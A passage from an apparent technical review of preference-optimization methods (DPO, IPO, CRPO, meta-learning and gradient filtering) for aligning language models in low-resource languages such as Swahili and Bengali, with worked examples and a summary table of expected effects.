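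Their own method, Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), ranks four answers to each target-language prompt:

1. the chosen answer in the target language
2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

CRPO gives the model an English example of a good answer while still placing the target-language version first. With the same data, it raised Llama 3's win rate to 62.2% in Swahili and 55.7% in Bengali. Mistral reached 52.0% and 48.6%, but Llama 2 stayed well below 50% in both languages.

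Part of the Swahili gain may come from the model answering in Swahili rather than English. When the team ranked even the rejected Swahili answer above the good English one, Llama 3's Swahili win rate rose further, to 67.1%, while results in the other four languages got slightly worse.

DPO on translated pairs should help in languages the SFT checkpoint already writes well, and may do harm in others. Pairs of the model's own answers look safer, since Zhang and colleagues found gains with them in four smaller European languages. The twelve-language design includes both kinds of DPO. If DPO on translated pairs clearly beats the SFT checkpoint in Swahili and Bengali across three seeds, the expectation of harm is wrong. If both kinds do worse than the checkpoint, the source of the answers isn't the main problem.

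### How a chosen response can become less likely

DPO can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while the chosen response becomes less likely. This can happen, for example, when a weak model can't separate the two without also raising the probability of a third response.

Suppose a model has three possible replies to the question about maize, each with a probability of one third. The rejected reply mixes Swahili with English, the chosen reply gives good advice in fairly natural Swahili, and the third is a fluent greeting with no advice. Suppose also that the model can distinguish them only by one internal feature, how natural the Swahili is, which is 1 for the rejected reply, 2 for the chosen one and 3 for the greeting.

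Training raises the weight on this feature from 0 to 2. The margin between the chosen and rejected replies grows by 2 nats, so the loss falls. But the chosen reply, which gives the good advice, is now only about a third as likely as before. Its probability is 11.7%, compared with 1.6% for the rejected reply and 86.7% for the greeting.

Real models have many features and can usually separate responses more precisely. The problem should be worse in languages the model represents only roughly. It may also matter more in those languages, because the lost probability could go to English or unintelligible text, while in English it would often go to other reasonable answers.

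A drop in the log-probability of chosen responses probably didn't cause the losses in Bengali and Swahili, at least on Llama 3. Lee and colleagues found that DPO widened the margin while the log-probability of chosen responses stayed close to its SFT level. The SFT loss added to DPO may have kept it there. A team using plain DPO should record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately in each language. If those of the chosen responses fall no further in Swahili than in English, the concern about low-resource languages is unfounded.

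### IPO: a prediction about noisy labels

IPO's target margin should help where many labels are wrong, because it limits the effect of each one. Where labels are clean, the model should learn somewhat less, because correct pairs also stop affecting training once they reach the target. Both predictions come from the mathematics and assume a beta large enough for training to reach the target. No study appears to have tested them in a low-resource language.

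DPO is sensitive to wrong labels in English. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped a growing share of the labels in UltraFeedback and compared each model with one trained on clean labels. DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% with no flips to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% as more labels were flipped. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO was also highly sensitive on safety data, with up to 30% of labels flipped.

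Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared DPO and IPO with noisy labels. "Low-resource" in their title refers to a shortage of labels, and they trained on English data. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue, the probe's labels were correct only 57–62% of the time.

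They call IPO the most robust method because IPO models trained on probe labels often did about as well as those trained on the original labels, while DPO showed the largest gap between the two. But IPO could also show a small gap if training on the original labels had helped little. On HH-RLHF, DPO with probe labels won more often than it lost against the SFT checkpoint for all five models, while IPO did so for only three.

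On two other datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in all ten comparisons. With random labels, the IPO loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so the model should stay close to the SFT checkpoint. If probe labels, which are more informative, produced worse answers, something was probably wrong with the IPO settings. The study is therefore only weak evidence that IPO handles noise better.

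Label smoothing, which makes DPO treat every label as possibly wrong, is a simpler remedy to compare with IPO. On the smallest model, DPO with probe labels lost to DPO with original labels by 63% to 17%. With strong smoothing, it lost by 33% to 25%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

The direct test is to train DPO and IPO on Swahili pairs that native speakers have checked, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. With three seeds, this takes 24 runs. If IPO loses as much quality as DPO when the noise increases, the prediction is wrong.

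### Languages that need more tokens

Tokenizers usually split text in low-resource languages into more tokens than the same text in English. *CAPO* argues that this makes DPO unfairly favour languages that need fewer tokens. For example, it claims that the same preference pair will have a larger margin in English than in Nepali.

Splitting a word into several tokens can change its average log-probability per token without changing the total. If a word has a probability of 0.065 as a single token, its log-probability is −2.7. If a tokenizer splits it into four pieces with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is still about 0.065 and the total log-probability is still −2.7, but the average per token is −0.7. Totals can still differ between languages because the model predicts one language less accurately.

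Training could produce a larger margin in the language that uses more tokens per response, which is the opposite of what *CAPO* claims. Suppose training adds 0.05 nats per token to the margin, and a response takes 100 tokens in English and 250 in Nepali. The margin is then 5 nats in English and 12.5 in Nepali. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair falls to 0.38 in English and 0.22 in Nepali. The English margin would be exactly at IPO's target, and IPO would start to reduce the Nepali margin because it is above the target.

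Which effect is larger depends on how much training changes each token in each language, and the paper doesn't measure this. Its data contain no Nepali and consist of 100 training pairs in each of eight translation directions, such as English to Turkish. Each pair compares a machine translation with a human correction. This is too little data to establish a general effect of tokenization.

The paper's remedy adds the ratio log π(chosen)/log π(rejected) to the margin. Because both logarithms are negative, this ratio falls when the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one does not change. For example, if the rejected response's log-probability stays at −50 and the chosen one's rises from −40 to −30, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The ratio is described in the paper as growing when the model prefers the chosen response more strongly, so the formula as printed works against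 its purpose, and the reported gains need another explanation.

A team can check for a tokenization effect by translating the same preference pairs into several languages and recording the total margin, margin per token and token count during training. If total margins grow at the same rate regardless of how many tokens a language needs, there is no effect to correct.

### Better starting points and filtered pairs

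Meta-learning tries to make a few target-language pairs go further. The method in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* works like this:

1. Take some preference pairs in one training language and make a trial update to the model.
2. Measure the updated model's loss on other pairs in that language.
3. Repeat this for other languages, then adjust the original model so that the loss after a trial update falls.
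4. Fine-tune the resulting model on the few pairs available in the target language.

The researchers applied meta-training to the policy in DPO and to the reward model in RLHF. With only 100 target-language pairs, they report win-rate improvements of up to 33.4% over the baselines. When French was the target, meta-training on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada worked about as well as meta-training on related Romance languages. If this result held for other targets, it would be useful for languages without well-resourced relatives.

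The advantage of meta-learning shrinks with more data. With 8,000 French pairs, the meta-learned version of BLOOM 7.1B had a win rate of 65.2%, compared with 56.9% for ordinary joint training across languages followed by DPO. With 40,000 pairs, joint training was ahead, 73.7% to 71.4%.

These experiments simulated scarcity by using a small part of a large dataset. The reward model that judged the answers was trained on the full dataset, which a team working on a low-resource language wouldn't have. The results therefore apply to a shortage of preference pairs, but not to a shortage of text or reliable evaluation.

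*CONGRAD* filters out preference pairs that seem to conflict with training on other languages. Each pair produces a gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model. Li and colleagues remove the conflicting parts of the languages' gradients and combine the rest into a shared direction. For each language, they then keep the half of the pairs whose gradients are closest to that direction.

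After five rounds, Llama 3 8B averaged a 73.2% win rate with the filter and 66.5% without it. In a separate run with four more languages that its tokenizer supports poorly, the filter raised win rates from 69.5% to 76.5% in Latvian, 74.3% to 75.5% in Lithuanian, 74.3% to 81.0% in Slovenian and 68.0% to 78.8% in Slovak.

A simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the largest score gaps, averaged 70.6% and achieved about 60% of the main improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested severely low-resource languages.

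The gradient filter may remove preferences that matter locally. In one pair it rejected, the preferred response described a Chinese family dinner with dumplings and the other described a Western banquet. It might similarly remove pairs about Kenyan maize varieties because they don't help in other languages. The evaluation used the Aya prompts, which avoid questions tied to a particular culture, so it probably wouldn't detect this loss. A team should test the filter on prompts that native speakers wrote.

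If native speakers can label only a few hundred pairs, Galatolo and Beloucif's probe is another option. On English data, DPO on a large set labelled by the probe beat DPO on the 500 original labels for four of five models. With somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels, training on those alone became better. The probe was 65–69% accurate on preference pairs in seven other languages, but all seven, including German and Japanese, are well-resourced.

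### Expectations by method and quality

A result is "measured" if a study observed it in at least one lower-resource language, and "inferred" if it follows from how the method works or from results in other languages.

| Method | Helpfulness | Natural language | Truthfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Early gain, then decline if the reward model is weak (inferred) | Preserved in Norwegian with a disfluent scoring model (measured) | Unknown | Better or worse, depending on which answers the reward model prefers (inferred) |
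| Rejection sampling | Small gain at answer time, little or none from fine-tuning (inferred) | Preserved if the model already writes well (inferred) | Unknown | Better or worse, depending on which answers the reward model prefers (inferred) |
| DPO | Worse than SFT in Swahili and Bengali with translated pairs, better in four smaller European languages with own samples (measured) | Preserved with own samples, at risk with translated pairs (inferred) | Unknown | From large improvements to almost no change, depending on the model and language (measured) |
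| IPO | Close to DPO, with an advantage if labels are noisy (inferred) | Same as DPO (inferred) | Unknown | Better in Bengali and almost unchanged in Swahili, on two models (measured) |
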